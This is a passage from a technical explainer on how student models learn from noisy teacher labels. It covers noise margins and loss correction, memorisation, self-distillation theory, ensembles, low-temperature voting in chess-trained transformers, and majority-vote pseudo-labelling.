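As long as $\varepsilon$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the bracket is positive, so the noise shrinks the differences between the labels' probabilities but keeps their order. If a network's probabilities approach the frequencies of the teacher's labels as the data grow, its error rate therefore approaches the best achievable one. With ten classes, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is 90%, and Rolnick and colleagues' noisiest MNIST mixture was just below it at 89.1%.

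In Priebe and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell slowly as evenly spread noise increased, until the noise approached the 90% limit. When all the wrong labels for a class were the same, the limit was 50%, as the margin condition implies.

Uneven noise causes a further problem when the true label is uncertain. Suppose 52% of film reviews of a certain kind are favourable, and the student cannot tell which. If the teacher mislabels a tenth of the favourable ones and makes no other errors, only 5.2% of its labels are wrong. But the share labelled "favourable" falls to 46.8%, so the student's top answer changes to "unfavourable". In this case the student's accuracy falls only slightly, from 52% to 48%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the only noise guaranteed to preserve the top answer, whatever the true probabilities, is noise that makes all the wrong labels equally likely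 for each input.

Lugosi's results limit how much uneven noise can cost when there are two classes. If the teacher's error rates on the two classes are $a$ and $b$, both below 50%, the student's final error rate can rise to at most

$$1 + \frac{2|a-b|}{1 - 2\max(a,b)}$$

times the best achievable one. With rates of 40% and 10%, that factor is 4. If a perfect classifier is possible, the best achievable error is zero, and the uneven noise costs nothing in the long run.

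A developer who knows the teacher's error rates can correct for them. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues proposed a method for two classes in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Call the labels $+1$ and $-1$, let $\ell(y)$ be the student's penalty under label $y$, and let $\sigma_y$ be the share of true $y$ labels that the teacher flips. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives the corrected penalty as

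$$\tilde{\ell}(y) = \frac{(1-\sigma_{-y})\,\ell(y) - \sigma_y\,\ell(-y)}{1-\sigma_{-1}-\sigma_{+1}}$$

The corrected penalty, averaged over the teacher's random flips, equals the ordinary penalty under the true label. For example, if the teacher flips 30% of labels in both classes, the corrected penalty is $(0.7\,\ell(y) - 0.3\,\ell(-y))/0.4$. An example whose true label is $+1$ keeps that label 70% of the time, and the average is $\ell(+1)$.

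The method can succeed even when the margin is negative, because it only requires the two flip rates to add up to less than 1. Suppose a teacher randomly mislabels 60% of unfavourable reviews and 10% of favourable ones. An ordinary student that can tell the two kinds apart would learn to call them all favourable, but with the corrected penalty it would still learn the right answers. As the sum of the rates approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so small chance variations in the data have large effects and the student needs many more examples.

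The error rates are hard to find out. Bakshi and Maity (2023) show in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* that if the rates are unknown, the noisy labels alone do not determine the best classifier in most problems. A developer then needs other information, such as some examples with true labels.

### Errors that depend on the input

These guarantees assume that the teacher's errors depend only on the correct label. Teacher B breaks that assumption because it never carries in addition. Its 45% error rate is far below the limit for even noise, but its margin on problems that need a carry is −1, so no amount of data will help the student.

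The margin condition still holds if it is applied to each group of inputs separately. Zhu and colleagues prove that when every input has one certain true label, the ideal student is right everywhere as long as the teacher's most common label for each input is correct. The teacher's error rate can vary from input to input. Where a wrong label is the most common, the student's error is permanent, and those inputs make up the term $r$ in the bound above.

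The teacher's overall accuracy still limits how many student errors such inputs can cause. The ideal student's top answer is wrong on a group of inputs only if the teacher is wrong on that group at least half the time, so the student's error rate can be at most twice the teacher's. If the teacher is 90% accurate, the ideal student's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

Human annotators' errors on CIFAR-10 are far from the worst end of that range. In the noisiest of several sets of human labels, 40% are wrong, so the limit would allow an error rate of 80%. Zhu and colleagues estimated how often the most common label was wrong by training one simple classifier on the human labels and another on the true ones, then comparing their predicted probabilities. They conjecture that the most common human label is wrong on at most 4% of images. The classifier trained on the human labels scored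 95.7%.

That classifier used image features from DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, and only its final layer learned from the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues found that a full network trained directly on noisy labels did worse as the noise increased. The student's design also affects how easily it learns a particular pattern of errors. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argues, with theory and experiments, that a network is more robust when its structure suits the true task better than it suits the rule behind the errors.

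### Noisy labels in language-model fine-tuning

Language models don't reliably stay accurate up to the threshold. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) trained three older models on 10,000 Yelp reviews with some of the labels flipped. The reviews fell into two classes, so an ideal student would lose no accuracy until half the labels were wrong.

| Model | No labels flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
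|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Part of the loss came from which labels were flipped. GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the flips were chosen by their estimated influence on the model. With the same number of random flips, it scored 82.3%, still 9 points below its score on clean labels.

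Chance in training mattered even more. Li and Sen trained Llama-2 on the 40% noise with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The model scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The noisy labels evidently contained enough information to learn the task, since one run lost nothing, but the other runs failed to extract it. A positive margin makes the right answer the ideal one, but a particular training run may still not learn it.

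Li and Sen also tested question answering about a passage, replacing some answers with ones picked at random from other questions. These errors are so scattered that no single wrong answer should be nearly as common as the correct one. Even so, Qwen2's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 68.0 to 60.9 at 20% noise and 49.7 at 40%. One possible reason is that the models memorised some of the wrong answers, which would violate the third premise of the averaging argument.

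Khan and Misri's results show how much the pattern of errors can matter well below the threshold. Replacing 10% of labels at random had no detectable effect on their student, while replacing 20% at random lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they instead replaced 20% of labels with the option most easily confused with the correct one, even though the correct label was still four times as common as the wrong one. Each figure comes from a single training run.

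They also estimated that the full set with 20% random errors gave the same accuracy as about 1,100 clean examples, and the set with confusable errors the same as about 455. Each set contained 2,270 correct labels, so the wrong labels reduced accuracy below what the correct ones alone would have given. The language model's real mistakes may be somewhat closer to the confusable kind. When a second language model labelled the test questions, it disagreed with the first on 33 multiple-choice answers, and in 16 of those it chose the option that Khan and Misri's method would have predicted.

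In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law, including mixtures in which more than half the answers were wrong. On coding questions, the share of poor or dangerous answers was 49% when 10% of the training answers were correct, 29% at 25% correct and 10% at 50% correct. They conclude that a model needs at least 50% correct data to recover reliably. But in their legal test with subtly wrong training answers, 90% of the model's answers were acceptable or better at 25% correct.

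Before this training, GPT-4o gave good or excellent answers to all 100 of the legal test questions, so it may have needed only a minority of correct examples to keep using what it already knew. The result therefore doesn't show that averaging worked with three wrong answers for every right one.

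## Memorised errors and retraining on a model's own predictions

The third premise of the averaging argument is that the student pools similar cases instead of memorising each label. Large neural networks can do either. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in an image dataset with a random one, and standard image classifiers still learned to reproduce the labels. The random labels had no pattern to find, so the networks must have memorised each one.

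### Shared patterns come first

Networks tend to learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Devansh Arpit and colleagues trained networks on images, some of which had random labels. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled images peaked early, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

Suppose a student trains on 1,000 photographs of cats, of which 800 are labelled "cat" and 200, picked at random, are labelled "dog". Early in training, becoming more likely to answer "cat" for every photograph improves the student's fit on 800 of them. Fitting one of the wrong labels improves its fit on only one photograph, and requires learning details that distinguish that photograph from the other cats. But once the student gives "cat" a probability of 80% for every photograph, the 200 wrong labels account for 64% of the total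 penalty, and the student can reduce the penalty further only by telling individual photographs apart. A student can therefore be more accurate midway through training than at the end.

*Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) found a similar order of learning when language models supplied the wrong labels. The task was parsing, or dividing a sentence into nested phrases. Midway through training, the student parsed some training sentences better than the teacher whose parses it was learning from. The student also matched the teacher's more accurate labels sooner than the less accurate ones.

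In Zhao's main tests, the teacher was Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, given 50 hand-labelled examples. The student was T5-base, with 220 million parameters. Zhao scored the models by how far their phrases overlapped with the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect score. The fully trained student scored 77.2 on newspaper sentences against the teacher's 74.5, and 65.6 on biomedical articles against 62.3. Zhao doesn't report that the students got worse after the midpoint, but a student trained only on the teacher labels that an earlier student had matched most closely did better, scoring 78.1 and 68.2. When the earlier student also relabelled the remaining sentences, the scores rose to 78.6 and 69.0.

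The student may have learned the accurate labels first only because they belonged to easy sentences, which the teacher was more likely to parse correctly. Learning speed is a poor guide to whether a label is correct when the errors follow a simple pattern. A student of Teacher B, who never carries, could learn to add without carrying at least as quickly as to add correctly, because the wrong rule is simpler, so stopping its training early would not help it avoid the error.

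### Networks that repeat the noise in their labels

In *Knowledge Distillation*, Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022) studied how networks that have fitted their noisy training labels behave on new images. In their example, 20% of the cats in the training set are labelled as dogs. A large network trained to fit every label calls up to 20% of new cats dogs, whereas a student that learned the most common label for cats would call every new cat a cat. They call the large network a sampler because its answers on new images resemble random draws from the noisy labels.

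The simplest sampler gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If a random 20% of the cat images in the training set are mislabelled, about 20% of new cat images will most closely resemble one of those and get the wrong label. Kaplun and colleagues prove that this method is a sampler when the label frequencies change smoothly from one image to the next. They prove a similar result for a simple neural network whose input is a single number. For larger networks, the evidence is experimental.

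The robust networks in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments do not necessarily contradict this. In most of those experiments, the same image appeared many times with conflicting labels, so no network could have memorised them all. Each image in Kaplun and colleagues' training set has only one label, which a network can memorise.

A sampler can be a good teacher even though it is a poor classifier. The new cats it mislabels depend on which training images had wrong labels and on chance in training, so a second sampler trained on different data will make mistakes on different cats. Across many such networks, a new cat gets the label "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time, so the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

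With a positive margin, a large enough ensemble, meaning a group of models that vote, will usually be right. For two classes and teachers trained on independent samples of sufficient size, Kaplun and colleagues prove that the ensemble's expected error is at most $\epsilon$ if the number of teachers $k$ satisfies

$$k \ge \frac{16\,\log(3/\epsilon)}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the smallest margin on any input. The number of teachers, like the number of labels, depends on one over the margin squared. For a margin of 0.6 and an error of 5%, the formula requires 182 teachers. If 40% of the cats had the wrong label, the margin would be 0.2 and the formula would require nine times as many. The guarantee is cautious, however. If 11 teachers each made independent errors on 20% of cats, their majority vote would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

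Kaplun and colleagues trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with 20% of the labels wrong. The wrong label depended on the class, as with cats and dogs. The teachers then labelled images from CIFAR-5m, a set of five million images resembling those in CIFAR-10, and students trained on those labels.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| One teacher | 81.3% |
| Vote of ten teachers | 87.8% |
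| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student, each image labelled by one of ten teachers at random | 90.0% |
| Student, each image labelled by a vote of ten teachers | 90.2% |
| Student of ten teachers trained on correct labels | 93.4% |

Labels from randomly chosen teachers are on average as inaccurate as labels from a single teacher. But because the teachers make different mistakes, the student is less able to predict which images have wrong labels. This student was almost as accurate as the one trained on votes, and producing its labels took a tenth of the computation.

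Even the student of a single teacher gained 5.5 points. This suggests that most of the teacher's memorised errors acted as random errors for the student, probably because they depended on small resemblances between new images and mislabelled ones. Some of the gain may have come from the extra images, since the teacher had trained on only 50,000. The students of noisy teachers still scored more than three points below the student whose teachers had correct labels.

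If the people labelling the images had called every outdoor cat a dog, using ten teachers would not have helped, because each teacher would have learned the same mistake.

### Born-again networks

Kaplun and colleagues' students had new images to learn from, but in self-distillation a student can improve on its teacher even though both have the same architecture and training images. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a teacher in the ordinary way. They then trained a new copy of the network, starting from different random weights, to predict the correct labels and match the teacher's probabilities. That student could then teach another, and so on.

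The students consistently had lower error than their teachers. The best image classifiers had error rates of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.5% on CIFAR-100. Each further generation helped less than the last, but averaging the predictions of several generations reduced error further.

The labels in these datasets are mostly correct, so noise removal is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Later work found that born-again networks do worse than ensembles of independently trained models, which suggests another explanation. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) describes a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which different networks learn different features of the same class. One network might recognise cars by their wheels and another by their windows. A self-distilled student learns some features from its teacher and finds others by itself, so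 it acts like a small ensemble, though a real ensemble of many networks can cover more features.

### How imitation reduces noise

Self-distillation can also make the student less sensitive to noisy training labels. Das and Sanghavi analysed this effect in ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

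With a single feature $x$, suppose each label is $y_i = \theta x_i + \eta_i$, where $\theta$ is the true weight and $\eta_i$ is random noise with variance $\gamma^2$. The teacher chooses the weight $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Let $S$ be the sum of the squared features, which measures how strong the signal is, and let $c = \lambda/S$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the teacher's weight

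$$w_T = \frac{\theta + \varepsilon}{1+c}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\sum_i x_i \eta_i}{S}$$

The penalty thus divides both the true weight and the error caused by noise by $1+c$. If the student imitates the teacher completely, it fits the teacher's predictions with the same penalty, so it divides by $1+c$ again. With an imitation weight of $\xi$, the student's targets are a mixture of the teacher's predictions and the original labels. Its weight is

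$$w_S = \left(1 - \frac{\xi c}{1+c}\right) w_T$$

The student's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance:

$$\theta^2\left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{\xi}{1+c}\right)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\lambda}\,\frac{c}{(1+c)^2}\left(1-\frac{\xi c}{1+c}\right)^2$$

As $\xi$ rises from 0 to 1, the bias grows and the variance shrinks. If the penalty is as strong as the signal, so that $c = 1$, the teacher's weight is half of $\theta + \varepsilon$. A student that imitates it completely ends up with a quarter. The variance falls from $\tfrac{1}{4}\gamma^2/\lambda$ to $\tfrac{1}{16}\gamma^2/\lambda$, a quarter of its former value. The squared bias rises from $\tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2$ to $\tfrac{9}{16}\theta^2$, which is 2.25 times as much. The student therefore has the lower error only if

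$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\lambda} > \frac{5}{3}\,\theta^2$$

In this example, self-distillation moves every prediction closer to zero, whether or not the prediction is correct. This helps if the noise is large enough and hurts otherwise.

The best imitation weight can be greater than 1. For one feature it is

$$\xi^* = \frac{(1+c)\,(\gamma^2/\lambda - \theta^2)}{c\,\gamma^2/\lambda + \theta^2}$$

At $c = 1$, $\xi^*$ exceeds 1 when $\gamma^2/\lambda$ is more than three times $\theta^2$. With that much noise, even a quarter of $\theta + \varepsilon$ is too much to keep. If $\gamma^2/\lambda$ is nine times $\theta^2$, for example, the ideal share is a tenth, so $\xi^* = 1.6$. The student's target is then 1.6 times the teacher's prediction minus 0.6 times the original label, so if the teacher predicts 10 and the label is 14, the target is 7.6. Das and Sanghavi call this "anti-learning" because the student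 moves away from the observed label.

They tested the idea on image classifiers, training only the final layer of networks pretrained on other images. In one test, they replaced half the labels in Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, with random wrong ones. The student was more accurate than its teacher by 8.5 percentage points at $\xi = 1$, 10.0 points at $\xi = 1.5$ and 8.6 points at $\xi = 2$. With correct labels, the student that imitated its teacher completely was no more accurate than its teacher.

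With a single feature, a developer could get the same benefit by choosing a better penalty for the teacher. With several features, self-distillation can do more than tuning the penalty, because the same $\lambda$ applies to all of them, while $\xi$ changes how strongly the student shrinks weak directions compared with strong ones. Das and Sanghavi prove that the best self-distilled student can beat the best ordinary ridge model, for instance when the directions with the strongest signal also have the largest true weights, and they also give cases in which it can't.

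Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, extend the analysis to any fixed training set and any test data, as long as squared error is the measure. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the teacher's test error and $D(\lambda)$ the average squared difference between its predictions and those of a student that imitates it completely. The best imitation weight is then

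$$\xi^*(\lambda) = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{R'(\lambda)}{D(\lambda)}$$

If a stronger penalty would reduce the teacher's error, $\xi^*$ is positive. If the penalty is already too strong, $\xi^*$ is negative, and the student undoes some of the shrinkage. Whenever the slope $R'(\lambda)$ is not zero, the student with the best $\xi$ is strictly more accurate than its teacher.

Much of this gain comes from correcting a poor choice of penalty. Dang and colleagues also compared the best student with the best teacher across all penalties. The student was more accurate on two of four real datasets (blog comments and air quality) but not on the other two (crime rates and CIFAR-10 images).

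### Self-distillation as label averaging

In classification, self-distillation can match the averaging argument more closely. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, analyse a classifier in which only the final layer is trained. They assume that all pairs of examples from the same class are equally similar, and more similar than pairs from different classes. They also replace the softmax with a linear approximation.

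Count the teacher as model 1, its student as model 2, and so on, with each model imitating the previous one completely. For a training example with $K$ possible classes, the probabilities from model $t$ are then

$$p^t\,(\text{its own label}) + (q^t - p^t)\,(\text{average label in its true class}) + (1-q^t)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

The numbers $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, and $q$ is larger. The first term represents memorisation of the example's own label, which fades quickly. The second represents pooling, and the third spreads probability equally over all the classes. Every training example gets the right answer if the margin in each class satisfies

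$$m > \frac{1}{(q/p)^t - 1}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.95. The teacher would need a margin of 1.71 to correct wrong labels, which is impossible, so it repeats every wrong label in its training set. The required margin falls to 0.66 for the second model, 0.34 for the third and 0.19 for the fourth. If 60% of cats are labelled correctly and 40% are labelled as dogs, the margin is 0.2, and the fourth model is the first to correct the mislabelled cats.

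The formula also shows that retraining on the same data becomes useless as the penalty on large weights approaches zero, because $p$ and $q$ both approach 1 and the required margin grows without limit. In that limit, the teacher memorises its labels completely. Its predictions on the training examples are then the original labels, errors included, so the student has no better information than the teacher had.

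In Das and Sanghavi's earlier theory for two classes, there is also a limit to how much label noise a student can correct. With few wrong labels, the teacher already corrects them, so no student is needed. With more, the teacher repeats every wrong label while the student corrects them all. When close to 50% of labels are wrong, neither can correct them. For one strength of regularisation, Das and Sanghavi prove that the student has the advantage when between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels are wrong.

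Jeong and Chung also propose an alternative to repeated rounds of retraining. It keeps the teacher's two most probable classes for each example and gives each a weight of one half. In their model, if every class has a positive margin, the correct label is always one of those two, and a single student then labels every example correctly. The student finds the correct label because that label appears in every pair for its class, while the other label varies.

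The difference was visible on CIFAR-100 when 85% of the labels were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes. The teacher scored 35.3%, its student 38.3%, the fourth model 38.4%, and the student trained on pairs of labels 42.2%. Every model scored far below 100% even though the correct label was by far the most common one in each class, so the assumptions about similarity evidently did not hold exactly.

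The student might benefit from the teacher's soft labels or from the removal of noise. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) studies a classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points with a flat boundary. The results were calculated with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but simulations agreed with them. When all the labels were correct, self-distillation improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noisy labels, the gains were larger and the teacher's hard labels were often nearly as useful as its soft ones.

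The gains were largest for medium-sized datasets. A teacher trained on few examples is too inaccurate to correct many labels, and one trained on very many leaves little room for improvement. Takanami and colleagues found part of this pattern in experiments on photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped. Self-distillation improved accuracy by about five points on medium-sized datasets and by almost nothing on large ones.

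### When further rounds stop helping

Repeated retraining eventually does harm if each student learns only from the previous model's predictions. Hossein Mobahi and colleagues proved this for a general form of regression in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020). As Jeong and Chung describe it, each round reduces the number of basis functions, the components from which the model builds its predictions. This prevents overfitting at first, but later makes the model too simple to fit the true pattern.

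The one-feature example behaves the same way. With $c = 1$, each round halves the weight. The table gives the expected error when $\theta^2 = 1$ and $\gamma^2/\lambda = 9$.

| Rounds of self-distillation | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 0.250 | 2.250 | 2.500 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.141 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.035 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.009 | 0.947 |

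The error is lowest after the second round, and after many rounds it approaches 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. A single round with the best imitation weight, 1.6, gives an error of 0.900, slightly lower than complete imitation gives after any number of rounds.

Pareek and colleagues reached a different conclusion by letting the imitation weight vary from round to round. If a developer chooses all the weights together to minimise the final model's error, an additional round cannot hurt in theory, because the weights can be chosen so that it has no effect. Each round also adds a degree of freedom. If the data vary in $r$ independent directions, all of different strengths, $r$ rounds are enough to set the shrinkage in each direction separately.

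This freedom is most valuable when the true signal lies entirely in the strongest direction, because the final model can keep that direction and remove nearly all the noise from the others. For such problems, Pareek and colleagues prove that $r$ rounds can reduce the error above the unavoidable minimum by a factor proportional to $r$, compared with either ridge regression or a single round. On real regression datasets, repeated self-distillation reduced the squared error by up to 47%. The theoretical advantage disappears if the directions have equal strength, since the method has to shrink them all equally.

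The guarantee that more rounds never increase the error depends on how the developer chooses the weights. Dang and colleagues considered choosing the best weight for one round at a time, with earlier rounds fixed. The error never rises if each new student's targets mix the previous round's targets with the previous model's predictions. It can rise if the original labels replace the previous round's targets in that mix, because then no weight is guaranteed to reproduce the previous model. Pareek and colleagues also use the original labels in every round, but they avoid this problem by adjusting all the weights together.

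A further theory, from Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, covers rounds that each use new inputs. They fit a linear model to noisy labels, then repeatedly train a successor on the latest model's predictions for a new batch. Each batch has fewer examples than features, so the successor recovers only part of the previous model. Because the lost part differs each time, random noise fades quickly, while a signal in a direction where the inputs vary strongly fades slowly.

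Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, and the inputs vary 25 times as much in the signal's direction as in any other. In Wu and colleagues' formula, each round then halves the error inherited from noise and keeps 25/26 (about 96%) of the signal. If the signal and the label noise both have strength 1, the total error falls from 1.07 to 0.69 after one round and 0.62 after two, then rises to 0.71 after three. More rounds are useful when the inputs vary even more in the signal's direction. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the model loses signal and noise at the same rate, and the error doesn't fall and then rise in this way.

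In classification, too many rounds of retraining can remove the signal. In Jeong and Chung's formula, $q^t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows, so the class probabilities approach equality. The correct class always keeps a small lead in the formula, but a real model would eventually lose it to small disturbances. Takanami and colleagues found that endless rounds with extremely strong regularisation can reduce a classifier to guessing if it has too few examples for the amount of overlap between the classes. In their model, most of the useful signal appears within the first few rounds, so stopping there was almost as good as tuning every setting.

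Developers can estimate the best stopping point or imitation weight without correct labels. Both Dang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues do this with generalised cross-validation, which uses a model's errors on its training labels to estimate its error on new data. But because the estimate is based on those labels, a model that reproduces a systematic error in them will appear accurate. In the one-feature example, labels that are too high by 0.2 for every unit of $x$ add 0.2 to the apparent value of $\theta$, and no imitation weight or number of rounds can separate that error from the true value.

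## Most probable answers and majority votes

The fourth premise of the averaging argument is that the user takes the student's most probable answer. When several teachers supplied the labels, this amounts to a vote among them.

### Why sampling cannot beat the best teacher

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues consider a student trained on answers from $k$ teachers, each equally likely to label any given input. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that teacher $i$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The labels then follow the average of the teachers' distributions,

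$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

and an ideal student under cross-entropy reproduces this average exactly. Suppose answer $y$ earns a score $r(x,y)$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A student that samples its answers has an expected score of

$$\sum_y r(x,y)\,\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_y r(x,y)\,f_i(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is teacher $i$'s expected score. On one input or over a whole test, the student's score is therefore the average of the teachers' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them.

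The proof fails if some teachers are more likely to label the inputs they understand. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each know their own field and guess in the other's. If the doctor labels only medical questions and the lawyer only legal ones, a student that samples its answers will be right in both fields and so outperform both teachers. Zhang and colleagues leave this case to later work.

### Low temperature as a vote

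As the temperature approaches 0, the student puts all its probability on the answer with the highest average probability across the teachers. If each teacher always gives the same answer to a question, this is the answer that more teachers chose than any other. A teacher that sometimes gives different answers in effect splits its vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student beats its best teacher at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that teacher by always giving its most probable answer.

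In one of their examples, five teachers each specialize in a different field. Each question has ten possible answers, and a teacher is always right in its own field and guesses uniformly at random elsewhere. Averaged over the teachers, the correct answer has a probability of $\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{10} = 28\%$, and each wrong answer has 8%. If the questions are spread evenly over the fields, every teacher scores 28%, as does a student that samples its answers, while a student that always gives its most probable answer scores 100%. But if the four teachers outside their field all made the same mistake, that wrong answer would have 80% of the vote.

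The vote can be right even when every teacher is usually wrong. If two teachers each give the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, and their wrong answers differ from each other, the correct answer averages 40% and each wrong answer averages 30%.

### Models that outplayed their chess teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each model had 50 million parameters and saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received only the moves and the result, without the board, rules or ratings. Zhang and colleagues then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

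At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

The players' moves could rarely be counted as votes on the same position, because after about 15 moves most games have reached a position that occurs nowhere else in the data. The models had to pool moves from similar positions instead.

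Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by proposing that a weak player may play reasonably well until making a serious blunder at a key moment, and that different players blunder in different ways. To check this, they took 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players and compared each of its near-zero-temperature moves with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, and in some it exceeded five percentage points. At the lower temperature, the model's moves still matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

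They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. However, players whose moves are more varied do not necessarily make more varied mistakes, and there were only three datasets. The models were also all the same size, and a rating of about 1500 may be the limit for a model of that size that cannot see the board.

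A simulation tested diversity more directly. Five artificial teachers each labelled data using a randomly altered version of the correct rule. A student at low temperature beat the best teacher when the alterations were large enough to make the teachers differ.

### Several answers from one teacher

A developer with only one teacher can ask it the same question several times. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, analyse this for numerical answers. If a teacher's answers vary around their mean with variance $\tau^2$, the average of $k$ answers has variance $\tau^2/k$. For the earlier student that fits a weighted sum of $d$ features to a teacher's answers on $n$ questions, the expected error beyond what is unavoidable becomes

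$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta + \frac{\tau^2 d}{k\,(n-d-1)}$$

With ten features, noise of variance 1 and 111 questions, asking each question five times reduces the second term from 0.1 to 0.02. Asking 555 different questions once each takes the same number of answers and reduces it to 0.018. Neither method changes the first term, because more answers only make the estimate of the teacher's average answer more precise, even if that average is wrong.

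Cui and Pei also used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to teach students to answer biomedical questions. They scored the students' answers by similarity in meaning to reference answers, with a maximum score of 1. The average score was 0.319 for students trained on one teacher answer per question, 0.346 for three and 0.353 for five. These scores are weak evidence about accuracy, because a false sentence can closely resemble a true one, and the students given more answers also had more text to learn from.

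When the answers are words or choices, the developer can take a majority vote. Voting removes errors that change from one sample to the next, but not errors the teacher repeats, like the misprints in Teacher A's table of sums. Only pooling across different questions can remove repeated errors.

For a language model that reasons in writing, a vote can also give a different result from a low temperature. Suppose a model solves a problem by one of three methods. It uses the first 40% of the time and gets a wrong answer, and it uses each of the other two 30% of the time and gets the right answer. At a temperature near 0, it uses the first method, because that is the most probable, and gets the problem wrong. A vote counts only the final answers, and 60% of those are right.

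### A correct answer given 40% of the time

Whether a vote succeeds depends on the margin between the correct answer and the most common wrong one. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 40% of the time. In the scattered case, six wrong answers each have a probability of 10%. In the concentrated case, one wrong answer has a probability of 45% and three others have 5% each. The table gives the chance that a vote selects the correct answer, with ties broken at random.

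| Answers in the vote | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 76% | 43% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 29% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 4% |

When the teacher's errors are concentrated, a majority vote over ten answers is slightly more accurate than a single answer because it eliminates the rare wrong answers. Larger votes reduce accuracy because they more reliably select the teacher's most common answer, which is wrong.

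Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two causes of a wrong vote for questions with two possible answers. If a model is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that a vote of $m$ samples differs from the model's more probable answer is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

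For $m = 32$ and $\rho = 70\%$, the vote is wrong at most 7.7% of the time. At $\rho = 30\%$, the wrong answer is more probable, so by the same limit the vote is wrong at least 92.3% of the time. Generally, one cannot tell from the model's answers alone which case applies, since a large majority can be wrong.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

A model can also be its own teacher. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers each unlabelled question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then updates the model to make rewarded answers more likely. The updated model generates the next round of answers, so the labels can change during training.

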